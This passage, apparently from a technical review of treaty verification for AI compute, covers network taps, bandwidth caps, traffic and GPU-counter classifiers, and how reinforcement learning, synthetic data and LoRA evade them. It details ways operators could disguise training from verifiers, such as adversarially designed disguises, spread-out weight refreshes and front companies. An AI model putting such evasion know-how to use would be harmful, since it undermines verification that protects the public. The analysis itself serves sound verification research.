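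A more serious uncertainty is how busy the storage links are. Cankaya assumes, based on figures from DeepSeek, that they run at 6 percent of capacity on average, and provides enough processing for 12 percent, so the operator would have to avoid filling all the storage links at once. This limit may be realistic for training, but Wu and colleagues found that loading KV caches for AI agents made storage connections the system's bottleneck. A data center that mainly serves agents might need several times as many chips in its storage taps.

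Supply could be a bigger obstacle than money if an agreement covered the whole world. Cankaya says his totals are for the current stock of AI chips, equivalent to about 15 million of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, but they match the 100 million that Epoch AI projects for 2027. The table gives totals for both stocks, with taps on the storage fabric and one level of the compute fabric.

| Part | For 15 million GPUs | For 100 million GPUs | Production |
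|---|---|---|---|
| Optical switches | 58,600 | 390,600 | About 10,000 in 2023, over 50,000 forecast for 2029 |
| Single-mode transceivers, if every pod needs new ones | 37.5 million | 250 million | About 71 million of the fastest types forecast for 2026 |
| Programmable chips | 0.23 to 0.41 million | 1.6 to 2.7 million | Probably a few million a year |

Even the current stock would need more than a year of the optical switch output forecast for 2029, and the larger stock would need nearly eight years of it. Cankaya reports that makers of both switches and transceivers are struggling to meet existing demand, though he thinks switch production could grow quickly if there were more orders. A sampler only has to connect one of many inputs to a single output, so manufacturers might be able to supply a simpler device than the switches in these forecasts. Many pods already have single-mode links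 and would need no new transceivers. Splitter supply is not a problem, since China Mobile alone accounts for about 200 million splitters over three years.

He would therefore install taps in stages. Edge taps would come first, storage taps would follow within months or a year, and taps on the compute fabric would take several years unless governments treated them as urgent.

### What engineers have built

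The capture systems at stock exchanges are the best evidence that fast taps work. Those at the German exchange use programmable chips and lose no packets. Cankaya lists several other products, including Neox's taps for links of up to 400 Gb/s and LDA's NeoTap X, which records a 100 Gb/s link and timestamps traffic to within 100 picoseconds. The NeoTap X has 60 terabytes of storage, enough for 80 minutes at full load.

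Cankaya also compares taps with a secure network card from the German company Infodas, approved for German, EU and NATO secrets. Its maker configures the chip in a secure facility after fabrication, so that a saboteur in the factory can't know in advance what the circuits will do. A treaty tap would be harder to protect than any of these devices, because the verifier would have to leave it in a building run by the party under suspicion. An exchange can keep traders away from its taps.

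Prototypes for AI verification are few and poorly documented. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention that Ulyssean in 2025 and the engineering company Amodo Design in 2026 prototyped network taps with physical hardware, but give no speeds or results. As of early December 2026, there was no known account by Ulyssean of its test, or by Amodo of a trial on a working AI cluster.

Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports a test of the equipment that would sit behind a tap. Engineers sent artificial traffic over a 400 Gb/s link to a server with 32 processor cores, which had to compute a fingerprint of every packet as it arrived. The server kept up with packets of 1,500 bytes or more when using the two faster kinds of fingerprint, but fell behind with packets of 512 bytes or less. At the minimum size of 64 bytes, a full link carries 595 million packets per second, more than the traffic generator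 could send. An operator might therefore try to overload a tap by sending many small packets, although a sudden change in packet size would look suspicious.

The engineers also tried Nvidia's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor, which would take up much less space than a server. It reached only about 162 Gb/s because each packet had to pass through the card's memory twice. Its successor, the BlueField-4, may do better. Nvidia lists it at 800 Gb/s with 64 cores, and Amodo had guessed that 32 to 64 cores might be enough for 400 Gb/s.

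Amodo concluded that one server per link would probably be unacceptable if a verifier has to watch more than 10,000 links, and plans to try programmable chips next. This objection applies to full capture, but with Cankaya's random sampling, one processor could serve all 256 links of a pod, so a data center with 200,000 GPUs would need about 800 processors.

Even a fast and accurate tap is useless if someone connects it to the wrong cable. *Verification SitRep*, Amodo's survey of the field's progress, rates methods for assuring that taps are correctly installed as "not on track", according to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. Lucid is setting up a trial on two servers with eight H100 GPUs each, at a government-funded research institute. An independent team will attack the system under the institute's test plan, including by routing traffic covertly,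 flooding the system and tampering with the hardware. Lucid has promised to publish the results even if they are bad. The network devices will limit traffic and report its metadata without copying the contents, so the trial won't test a full tap. But the devices must still sit in the path of live traffic, and Lucid says the hardest parts of scaling up to 100,000 accelerators are the number of such devices and the assurance of their installation.

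## Telling workloads apart by traffic volume and pattern

The easiest test a verifier can apply to a tap's output is to count the bytes. Copies of a large model exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second in training and usually far less when they serve users, so a limit between these rates should separate the two. The verifier can set an alarm for traffic above the limit or use special equipment to cap traffic at that level. With more effort, the verifier could also train a program to recognize workloads from the timing of bursts, the sizes of transfers and which machines exchange data.

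### Setting a cap

Kulp and colleagues originally proposed the cap as a "Fixed Set", a small group of chips that the manufacturer wires tightly together and that are hard to connect to other chips. Scher and Thiergart adapted the idea to chips already in use. They would keep the fast links inside a pod and slow down the links that leave it, which requires access to the data center but no new chips.

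Their example uses the figures that Meta published for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights. Each copy of the model occupied 128 H100 GPUs for most of its training, so they take 128 GPUs as the pod. A training step lasted 6.2 seconds. With two bytes per number, each pod would have to send, and also receive,

405 × 10^9 × 2 bytes ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 gigabytes per second.

For inference, they start from Meta's test on 16 GPUs, which processed about 5,000 prompt tokens per second. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify one. A pod eight times as large needs

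5,000 × 8 × 17 bits = 680,000 bits, or 85 kilobytes, per second.

Training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference. Scher and Thiergart set their cap close to the inference figure because some training methods communicate much less. They assume that such methods could reduce the training figure by a factor of 10,000, to 13.1 megabytes per second, and they want to slow even that kind of training about a hundredfold. Their cap is therefore 125 kilobytes per second (1 Mb/s) in each direction, about one and a half times what inference needs.

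No operator could work under this cap all the time, because loading the model's 810 gigabytes would take 75 days. An ordinary training step would take at least as long, since the gradient is as large as the model. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose network equipment with a physical switch that sets the speed to either 1 Mb/s or 400 Gb/s, and suggest allowing the fast setting about once every 48 hours. At 400 Gb/s, one link could load the model in 16 seconds, so the verifier could keep the fast periods short. Inspectors and cameras could check the switch without learning anything about the operator's code, weights or data. The pod might also need a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, because a hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone could carry enough data for some kinds of training.

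The cap also has to stop pipeline parallelism between pods. Scher and Thiergart assume a model that uses only 5,000 numbers per token, which is narrow for its size. At two bytes per number, 125 kilobytes per second is enough for 12.5 tokens per second. Even if compression raised that rate a hundredfold, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's.

A cap does not stop training inside the pod. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, the pod's 128 accelerators could perform about 1.6 × 10^24 operations in a year.

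Inference is already fast enough to exceed the cap. At DeepSeek's production rate of about 1,500 output tokens per second per GPU, a pod of 128 GPUs would send 384 kilobytes per second at two bytes per token, which is three times the cap before any packaging. The verifier would have to raise the cap whenever operators bought faster chips or found quicker ways to serve a model.

A much higher cap would still greatly slow ordinary training. The 72-GPU rack serving the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 sends about 180 megabytes per second of packaged tokens. A cap of 200 megabytes per second would allow that traffic, but one copy of the model in training would need nearly two hours to send its 1.342-terabyte gradient. If training steps normally take ten seconds, training would be at least 670 times slower. The main reason to choose a lower cap is to limit low-communication training, so the right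 cap depends mostly on how well low-communication methods work.

The verifier also has to decide where to apply the cap. In DeepSeek's serving system, each node that generates answers exchanges about 171 gigabytes per second with the other nodes in its group of 18. A cap around each node would make this lawful service impossible. The cap would have to go around the whole group, which has 144 GPUs, slightly more than Scher and Thiergart's pod.

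Some researchers instead use link speed to decide which chips an agreement should cover. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* quotes a draft agreement that requires operators to register clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips in different places count as one cluster if the links between their nodes add up to more than 25 Gb/s. That threshold would be far too high for a cap on training, since two small training runs in a July 2026 experiment averaged only 16 to 24 Gb/s.

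### A test on four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran that experiment on their two-node cluster of four Nvidia A100 GPUs to find a limit that would stop training without disturbing inference. Besides the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, they trained a small mixture-of-experts model to check that the result didn't depend on one design. For inference, they served a language model, an image generator and a video generator.

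| Work | Model | Traffic between the nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 2 to 3 GB/s on average |
| Training | Mixtral, 3.7 billion weights | 2 to 3 GB/s on average |
| Text | Llama 2, 70 billion weights | About 10 kB/s on average |
| Images | Stable Diffusion XL | Peaks of about 700 kB/s |
| Video | Wan2.2 | Less than for images |

Training produced at least 200,000 times as much traffic as text generation. It produced about 3,000 times as much as image generation at its peaks, although Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe that gap as roughly an order of magnitude.

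The proposed limit is 1 megabyte per second between nodes. As a hard cap, it would have made the Llama run impractically slow. The gradient of an eight-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so a single exchange would take about four and a half hours, and the run's 400 steps would have taken at least 74 days.

The limit is much closer to the lawful traffic than to the training traffic. Image generation peaked at 70 percent of the limit, while training traffic was 2,000 times the limit. A limit of 40 megabytes per second would have been about 50 times the image generation peak and about one-fiftieth of the training traffic. But the lower limit actually used leaves less room for low-communication training, which was also tested, using DiLoCo.

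When the rate limit serves as an alarm, it needs a second rule, because the alarm checked the rate only at the monitor's 15-second readings and could miss a burst between them. A second alarm therefore covered any total above 2 gigabytes in an hour. That total averages 0.56 megabytes per second, so the hourly rule is stricter than the rate limit for steady traffic. An image service that ran constantly at 700 kilobytes per second would stay under the rate limit but send 2.5 gigabytes in an hour. A hard cap avoids the problem of missing bursts between readings because it applies continuously.

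### How far the result reaches

In the experiment, a limit separated small examples of training and inference, but production systems are very different. The language model ran on one node, so the test did not include the heavy traffic of a model spread over many nodes or the transfer of KV caches between machines.

The load was also light. In their comparison of text and images, a request arrived every two seconds and the text answers had about 500 words. That is roughly 330 tokens per second from two GPUs, or a ninth of DeepSeek's production rate per GPU. Their estimate of 1.44 megabytes per second for a busy 72-GPU rack exceeds the limit they propose. They say, though, that the parties could negotiate a higher limit if the operator showed that its service needed one, and that limits should fit the kind of inference a cluster runs.

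The limit was chosen largely by looking at graphs of the runs, and was then reported to separate those same runs. This is reasonable for a prototype, but it doesn't provide an error rate. Measuring how often the limit raises a false alarm would require testing it on workloads that weren't used to choose it.

The most serious weakness in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's scheme is that the operator runs the monitoring. The verifier supplies the program, but the operator installs it on its own nodes and vouches that it covers every link between nodes and that nobody has altered the readings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable" and think an average developer could falsify the reports without much effort. The program also counted only traffic on the main network card and inside the node, so it would have missed anything on a management network.

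Taps would help here because they count traffic on the cable instead of relying on what a node reports about itself, but they would have to cover every cable. A passive tap also can't enforce a cap, because it only receives a copy of the light and a cap needs a device in the path of the traffic. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Amodo Design built a prototype of such a device in 2026. It uses a network card with its own processor to limit the traffic of a single tray, the unit that slides into a rack. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider the prototype a success but give no speeds or test results. Such a card is separate from the node's main processor, so it should be harder to bypass than a monitoring program, but the verifier would still have to keep the operator from reprogramming it.

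### Recognizing jobs by their pattern

Supercomputing centers had a version of this problem long before large language models. They grant scientists computing time for a stated purpose, and Peisert (2010) asked how a center could tell whether a program had served that purpose. Whalen, Engle and colleagues (2012), in *Network-Theoretic Classification of Parallel Computation Patterns*, classified programs solely from the messages passed between computers. They used graph theory, treating the computers as a graph in which two are connected if they exchanged messages.

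Whalen, Peisert and Bishop (2013), in *Multiclass Classification of Distributed Memory Parallel Computations*, were also concerned about misuse, at a time when computing power had begun to appear on the black market. Using more than 100 gigabytes of data, they achieved an F1 score of 90 percent across 29 classes of computation. An F1 score combines the share of a class that the classifier finds with the share of its labels that are correct. Random guessing among 29 equally common classes would score about 3 percent. The result suggests that a verifier could often recognize a declared simulation, at least when nobody is imitating one.

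Better evidence on AI training comes from a cloud provider whose customers rent GPUs to train language models but keep their configurations private. When a job slows down, the provider's engineers don't know which machines belong to it. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), some of whose authors work at Huawei Cloud, describes a program that identifies which machines belong to each job from records of network flows. Each record gives a flow's start time, duration, size, two endpoints and the switches it passed through. The switches supply these records by mirroring part of the traffic, but taps that kept only metadata could provide most of the same information.

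The program starts with the graph and puts any two GPUs that exchange data in the same group, because on this platform they must belong to the same job. It merges any groups that share a member. Some jobs are still split across several groups, because tensor-parallel traffic stays inside the machines and never reaches a switch, so the program also merges groups that occupy exactly the same set of machines.

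The program then works out what each pair of GPUs is exchanging. Long gaps between flows mark the boundaries between training steps. Within a step, pipeline transfers between two GPUs all have the same size, while a gradient exchange is so large that it breaks up into flows of several sizes. The program labels a pair as pipeline-parallel if it usually finds one flow size per step, and as data-parallel otherwise. Lost packets and incomplete records cause some mistakes, which the program corrects with a further rule. If GPU A combines gradients with B, and B with C, then A and C must be in the same data-parallel group.

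The program found 19 jobs on a cluster of 2,880 GPUs from one minute of records, and the engineers confirmed the result by hand with the users. Jiang and colleagues also tested it on five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, whose configurations they knew. From one minute of records, the program labeled 96 percent of the pairs correctly, and the correction rule raised that to 100 percent. It also reconstructed the timing of a 1,024-GPU job to within 0.3 percent, or 0.03 seconds for a ten-second step.

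The program solves an easier problem than a verifier's because it assumes every job is a training job, so it never has to distinguish training from inference or simulation. The customers also had no reason to be deceptive.

The program's rules would misclassify some lawful work. It would probably label a simulation's halo exchanges as pipeline parallelism, because the messages are all the same size, and KV cache transfers as data parallelism, because their sizes vary. A verifier could catch these errors with further rules about timing and which machines exchange data, but Fourier transforms would still be hard to classify.

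The rule that merges groups on the same machines would also make the program count two separate jobs as one if each used half of the GPUs in those machines. That error is minor for a cloud engineer, but it could keep a verifier from noticing an undeclared job running beside a declared one.

Finding the graph also requires records from all the links at the same time. Cankaya's random sampling can't supply them, because it reads only one link at a time. The verifier would have to install a receiver on each link, which costs much more, or accept records from the operator's switches, which means trusting equipment the operator controls.

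### Error rates from GPU counters

There seems to be no published test of how often a classifier working from network taps mistakes inference for training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) provide the closest comparison in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, using counters inside the GPU. They took nine readings per second, including power use, temperature, memory in use and the traffic between the GPU and the rest of the computer. Their classifier is a random forest of 400 decision trees that vote on whether the GPU is training a model.

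The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. The runs included training, inference, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of the runs, they disguised training as something else, using 20 families of disguise. In each of five rounds, they devised new disguises to evade the current classifier, then retrained it with the new examples.

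| Test | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| All runs, judged in 30-second windows | 98.2% |
| Undisguised work on a GPU model absent from the training data | At least 99.4% |
| Disguises that were in the training data | 100% |
| New disguises on several GPUs | At least 99.6% |
| New disguises on average, without those in the next row | 95.2% |
| New disguises designed with knowledge of an earlier classifier | 43 to 87% |

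In the test on all runs, the classifier found 98.9 percent of the training and raised a false alarm on 3.06 percent of the other work. The last row of the table is the most relevant to a treaty, because a state that wanted to cheat would study the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari treat that row as a disaster scenario in which the developer has stolen the classifier from the regulator. But rival states might well insist on inspecting any classifier that could be used to accuse them of a violation, so the operator might have a copy from the start.

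Retraining also worked only after the defenders had examples of a disguise. Before that, some disguises in the early rounds fooled the classifier almost every time. A verifier in a real data center wouldn't receive labeled examples of successful cheating.

Rahman and Tajdari are optimistic because training uses extra energy that an operator can't avoid. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a token uses roughly three times as much energy as processing it in inference. This is a good argument if the verifier knows how many tokens the chip processed, but the counters don't measure that. A chip that trains slowly can use the same power as one that serves users quickly.

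The tests were also small. No run used more than eight GPUs, and the average run lasted under three minutes, whereas a large training run lasts weeks on thousands of chips. With about 21 disguised runs per family on average, the rates for individual disguises are rough. The paper attributes the strong results on several GPUs partly to traffic over NVLink. None of the nine readings measures NVLink traffic directly, so the classifier must have relied on the traffic's indirect effects.

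Rahman and Tajdari assume that secure hardware prevents the operator from changing the counter readings or replacing the software that collects them. Taps don't require secure hardware on the chip, but every cable needs protection. A verifier with both counters and taps could compare them, for example by checking whether the GPUs' power use drops when the taps record a gradient exchange. To deceive the verifier, an operator would then have to make the two kinds of evidence agree.

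### False alarms

A false-positive rate of 3.06 percent sounds low, but a data center runs a lot of lawful jobs. Suppose it runs 1,000 a day and the classifier makes one decision about each. The expected number of false alarms is

1,000 × 0.0306 ≈ 31 per day,

or about 11,000 a year. If one hidden training job also runs each day and the classifier catches it 98.9 percent of the time, only about one alarm in 32 is real. In Rahman and Tajdari's test, by contrast, 97 percent of the alarms were correct. The difference comes from the mix of work, because 62 percent of their runs were training. The classifier has the same error rates in both cases.

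A thousand jobs a day is a modest number for a large research machine. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) counted 75,703 GPU jobs in one month on Perlmutter, an American science supercomputer with about 7,200 GPUs, excluding jobs shorter than three minutes. That is about 2,400 jobs a day, which would cause roughly 75 false alarms. But 85 percent of the jobs used only one node and would barely register on taps between nodes. The other 11,520 jobs that month would cause about 11 false alarms a day.

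The calculation treats 3.06 percent as a rate per job, but Rahman and Tajdari measured it per 30-second window. A one-hour job contains 120 such windows. If errors were independent and a single suspicious window triggered the alarm, 98 percent of lawful one-hour jobs would trigger it. If the verifier instead required most of a job's windows to look like training, false alarms would almost disappear.

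In practice, the classifier's errors are unlikely to be independent. A simulation that resembles training in one window will probably resemble it in the next, and again when the same scientist reruns it a week later. Watching for longer removes random errors but not these systematic ones. Missed violations are also unlikely to be independent. A disguise that the classifier catches 43 percent of the time would be very unlikely to survive 30 independent checks, but one that works today may well work all month.

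The verifier can also require stronger evidence before raising an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier outputs a probability, so a regulator could set a low threshold to catch more training, and a cloud provider could set a high one to avoid bothering customers. To limit false alarms to one a day from 1,000 lawful jobs, the verifier would need a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, about a thirtieth of the measured rate. The classifier would then miss more disguised training, though it isn't clear how much more.

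Even a classifier that perfectly detected training would flag lawful work if the agreement limited only large training runs. Researchers constantly train small models and adjust existing ones, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that experiments account for a significant share of chip use. The verifier therefore needs to know both whether a job is training and how large it is.

A program like the one Jiang and colleagues built could use network records to show how many accelerators belong to a job and how long it runs. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, 1,024 accelerators perform about 10^24 operations in a month, a tenth of the 10^25 used for the largest models of 2024. Four accelerators running for an hour perform about 6 × 10^18, so it would take more than 1.7 million such jobs to reach 10^25. A verifier could start with the largest jobs and ignore most alarms about small ones,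 as long as the taps would show whether many small jobs were exchanging results.

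## Reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation

Reinforcement learning is hard to recognize from its network traffic because most of the chips in a run may be doing inference. A classifier could correctly label all of those chips as doing inference, and the verifier would still miss the training run they belong to.

### The loop

Developers use reinforcement learning after pretraining, mostly to make a model better at tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The model attempts many tasks, and each attempt is called a rollout. A program scores the rollouts, for instance by running tests on the code the model wrote. The training software then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring rollouts more likely. The machines that generate rollouts load the new weights and start again.

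*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run for a 32-billion-parameter model. In each round, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 256 problems, and the software compared each answer's score with those of the other 15. If all 16 answers to a problem scored the same, they were no use for training, so the machines generating answers kept running until they had a full batch of useful ones.

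Many developers split their GPUs into generators and trainers, as in the experiments in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). In *FlashNext-RL*, Yao and He (2026) describe such a run at the data company Snowflake. They trained a 125-billion-parameter model to fix software, using four nodes with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs each. Three nodes generated rollouts and one trained the model, and a round took 22 minutes on average.

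| Stage | Traffic between nodes in each round |
|---|---|
| Generating and scoring | Mostly text and commands, because each copy of the model fits on four GPUs in one node |
| Returning the rollouts | About 39 million tokens, plus 37 GB of routing records |
| Updating the weights | No gradients, because all eight training GPUs are in one node |
| Sending the new weights | About 260 GB to each generating node |

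The routing records are needed because the model is a mixture of experts. The training software sometimes picks different experts for a token than the serving software did, which disrupts learning. The generating machines therefore record which experts they used, at 960 bytes per token. The tokens themselves take four bytes each, or about 160 megabytes in total, so the records make the return traffic more than 200 times larger.

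A tap between these nodes would record no gradient exchange, because the training fits onto one node. Yao and He worked hard to achieve this, and larger models need more than one node. In *WeightBridge*, Jiang, Hsia and colleagues (2026) tested their weight-transfer software on Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI, with 32 nodes for training and 32 for generation. Taps between those training nodes would record plenty of traffic.

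### How much of the work is generation

In Yao and He's run, 24 of the 32 GPUs generated rollouts, but the training node still spent a quarter of each round waiting for rollouts. Jaghouar and colleagues report that generation used about 4.5 times as much computation as training, or 82 percent of the total.

Generating a token takes about two operations per active weight, and training on it takes about six. If a model trains once on every token it generates, generation accounts for only a quarter of the operations. For generation to use the reported 4.5 times as much computation as training, the model would have to generate more than 13 tokens for each one it trained on. INTELLECT-2 did discard some answers, but probably not that many, so the reported figure may reflect the GPUs' capacity rather than the operations they performed. Memory speed limits the decode phase, so generation needs many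 chips for relatively few operations.

Snowflake's figures show the same gap. The model wrote about 23 million tokens per round, which takes roughly 2.8 × 10^17 operations, while training took about 1.4 × 10^18. Writing the tokens therefore took only a fifth as many operations as training, but used three times as many GPUs. Reading files and test results adds to the operations used for generation. Generation's share of the compute depends heavily on whether a verifier counts chip-hours or operations.

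### Refreshing a trillion-parameter model

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. Every refresh sends 1 TB to each copy of the model that generates rollouts, so the average rate for each copy is

1 TB ÷ time between refreshes.

The last column of the table assumes that the operator sends only the weights that changed, and that this makes each refresh 100 times smaller.

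| Time between refreshes | Data per copy per day | Average rate | Average rate, changes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 288 TB | 3.3 GB/s | 33 MB/s |
| 22 minutes | 65 TB | 760 MB/s | 7.6 MB/s |
| 3 hours | 8 TB | 93 MB/s | 0.93 MB/s |
| Loaded once, kept for 30 days | 0.03 TB | 0.39 MB/s | – |

Refreshing the weights every five minutes moves 8,640 times as much data as loading the model once a month, and refreshing them every three hours moves 240 times as much. A verifier who knows that the traffic consists of weights can therefore easily tell reinforcement learning from ordinary serving. Telling them apart by volume alone is much harder. During pretraining, one copy of this model would send about 400 GB of gradients per second, assuming two-byte numbers and ten-second steps. Even five-minute refreshes produce less than a hundredth of that traffic, which is also less than the KV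 cache traffic sent by one of DeepSeek's prefill nodes.

The weights usually arrive in a burst. A node with eight 400 Gb/s links could receive 1 TB in 2.5 seconds, though preparing and loading the weights takes longer. Snowflake's 260 GB took about 19 seconds, while Moonshot's software refreshes models of about 1 TB in 20 seconds or less, according to *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

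A verifier also can't assume that the training machines send the weights separately to every generator. In *WeightBridge*'s scheme, the training machines together send each weight once, and the generating machines pass the pieces on to one another. Kimi K2 takes up 2.05 TB at two bytes per weight, so eight generating copies of it need at least 16.4 TB in total, but only an eighth of that leaves the training machines. The rest moves between the generating copies, which would have little reason to exchange data if they were serving customers.

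### Sending only the changes

Operators have commercial reasons to shrink these transfers. In one production workload that Jiang, Hsia and colleagues observed, GPUs spent up to 27 percent of their time waiting for new weights.

Most of the weights don't need to be sent, because rounding hides the changes to them. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) explains how this happens. The trainer keeps precise weights, but both trainer and generators compute with a rounded two-byte version, which cannot represent a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.01 has to move by about 0.00004 before its rounded value changes. A typical update in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003, so this would take around 13 updates in the same direction.

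In models with up to 7 billion parameters, they found that about 99 percent of the rounded weights stayed the same from one step to the next. Sending only the changed weights reduced a 14 GB transfer to 140 MB, and the generating machines could still reconstruct the weights exactly. Hu and colleagues found that transfers were 60 to 101 times smaller in models with up to 671 billion parameters. Coarser number formats round away even more of the changes. In their test of a one-byte format on a 30-billion-parameter model, only 0.07 percent of the weights changed.

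Companies already use this method. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the coding-software company Cursor, describes a training run that sent only compressed differences between versions of the model and generated its rollouts in clusters across the United States and Europe.

This is a serious problem for bandwidth caps. A refresh of the trillion-parameter model at a hundredth of its full size is 10 GB. Sending it would take 2.8 hours under the 1 megabyte per second cap that Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed, or five hours if the operator also stayed below their alarm threshold of 2 GB per hour. It would take 22 hours under Scher and Thiergart's lower cap, though an operator could also send a full set of new weights about once every 48 hours by using their fast setting.

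The rollouts have to be sent back under the same bandwidth cap, but they are small. At two bytes per token, the 39 million tokens in one of Snowflake's rounds would take 78 seconds to send at 1 megabyte per second. The routing records would take ten hours, so an operator under a cap would probably go without them and accept less stable learning.

Training would still be slow. With one refresh every five hours, the 400 steps in Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments would take 83 days. An operator could speed this up by taking several training steps between refreshes. More than 98 percent of the weights were still unchanged after eight steps, so the size of each transfer would at most roughly double. The trainers would also have to fit inside one capped group, or their gradients would have to travel between groups under the cap too. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that traffic limits may not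 work against reinforcement learning, and they didn't test this.

### The trace that remains

A verifier can still look for repeated one-way transfers of similar size from a small group of machines to a larger group, which sends text back. An ordinary service also loads models repeatedly, for example when demand rises and the operator starts more copies, but those loads usually carry the same weights each time. If a tap kept a hash of each load, reloading an unchanged model in the same format would produce the same hash, while every refresh in reinforcement learning would produce a new one. An operator could hide a match by packaging the same weights differently each time, but that would only make an honest service look suspicious.

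Timing helps detect a run when it is synchronous, meaning that the generators stop and wait for new weights. In Snowflake's run, training overlapped with generation, but each weight refresh still paused all 24 generating GPUs. Taps on their links could detect these pauses of about 19 seconds every 22 minutes.

Fully asynchronous designs remove this rhythm. With *WeightBridge*, the trainers can resume work while the new weights are held in main memory, and the generators can keep producing output until their copy arrives. In *RLBoost* (2025), each generating machine fetches the latest weights independently, so the transfers needn't happen at the same time.

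INTELLECT-2 generated rollouts on volunteers' machines around the world. Relay servers passed on 62 GB of weights in an average of 14 minutes, at about 590 megabits per second. The transfer took so long that the generators worked with weights at least two steps old. In an earlier test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Jaghouar and colleagues found that delays of up to four steps did no harm. If larger models tolerate similar delays, an operator could spread a 1 TB refresh evenly over three hours. A verifier would then see a constant stream of 93 megabytes per second instead of bursts, and that stream could pass for many other kinds of traffic.

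The operator could also have the same GPUs take turns generating and training. Hu and colleagues note that the new weights then usually stay within each node, where taps between nodes would miss them. But every node would take part in training, so if the run used many nodes, their gradients would cross the tapped links. If separate groups of machines generate and train, the gradients can stay inside a small core, but the training group has to send new weights to the generating group. An operator can keep both gradients and weights off the tapped links only if the whole run fits below the level of the taps, for example in one large rack.

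### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is text that a model writes for use in later training. Producing it doesn't require gradients or repeated weight updates, so the traffic inside the cluster looks the same as when the model serves customers.

The synthetic data is also small. At two to four bytes per token, a trillion tokens take up 2 to 4 TB, which fits on a single disk. Cankaya's 256-GPU pod could generate that many tokens in 30 days and would send an average of only 0.8 to 1.5 megabytes per second to storage.

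The best clue is probably where the pod's text goes. If the pod served customers, its answers, packaged for transmission, would leave the building at about 96 megabytes per second. If the pod is busy all month and almost nothing leaves, its output must be used inside the building. It could still be doing lawful work, such as running coding agents for the company's own engineers. Timing is a weaker clue. Customers' requests rise and fall over the day and batch generation can run at a constant rate, but many honest operators would fill the quiet hours with batch jobs.

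An operator could hide the purpose of generated text by sending it to a front company that posed as a customer, then bringing it back later as a few terabytes of ordinary files. It could also serve real customers, save the answers and train on them months later. In that case, the taps would have recorded genuine customer traffic. Recomputing the outputs could confirm which model produced them, but not what the operator planned to do with them.

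A verifier may therefore do better to look for the training that uses the synthetic data. Pretraining on a trillion synthetic tokens produces the same gradient traffic as pretraining on a trillion human-written ones. The verifier could also compare hashes of the generated files with hashes of the files a training cluster reads, but filtering or reordering the text would prevent a match.

### Training a small set of added weights

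Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a model's existing weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones, so only the added weights need gradients. For a block of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, or about 67 million, LoRA might add two thin blocks of 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192, which multiply together into a correction of the same shape as the original. The two thin blocks contain 262,144 weights in total, 1/256 as many as the full block.

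If the same ratio held throughout the 671-billion-parameter model, its gradient would shrink from 1.342 TB to 5.2 GB. With 16 nodes per copy and ten-second steps, each node would send about 66 MB per second instead of 17 GB. A DeepSeek prefill node sends KV cache at nearly 80 times that reduced rate, so a threshold high enough to allow modern serving would miss this kind of training. A tight cap of 1 MB per second would still slow the training a lot, because sending 5.2 GB would take almost an hour and a half, though thinner blocks would shorten that time.

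LoRA combines well with reinforcement learning because the generators already have the fixed weights and need only the updated adapter weights. This shrinks a refresh of the trillion-parameter model at one byte per weight from 1 TB to about 4 GB, without further compression. The traffic inside each copy doesn't shrink in the same way, because the chips still have to run the whole model forwards and pass corrections back through it.

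LoRA normally adjusts an existing model, so it is a bigger concern for a limit on post-training than for one on pretraining. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test LoRA and suggest that future work should check whether anyone could pretrain a model with it.

### Whether generation counts as training

Whether reinforcement learning or synthetic data generation violates an agreement depends on which activities the agreement limits. Scher and Thiergart's example agreement limits only pretraining, so an operator could do any amount of reinforcement learning without violating it.

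Existing laws count more than the original training run toward a model's training computation. The recitals of the European Union's AI Act explicitly include synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. California's SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but doesn't mention synthetic data.

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025 would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and post-training runs above 10^23. The lower limit for post-training makes sense if the parties already have strong models, because they could improve those models with much less computation than it took to build them.

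Such a limit also has to specify whether rollouts count. Suppose an operator may use 10^23 operations to update weights and generation does not count. If the model trains once on each token it writes, the total is about 1.3 × 10^23. At the ratio reported for INTELLECT-2, it is 5.5 × 10^23. Excluding generation also encourages operators to shift work to it, for instance by having a strong model write large amounts of carefully checked text to train a weaker one.

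A broad definition closes that loophole but is much harder to verify, because the same computation would be lawful if its output went to a customer but would count towards the limit if the output were used for training. Network taps alone can't establish which use the operator intended.

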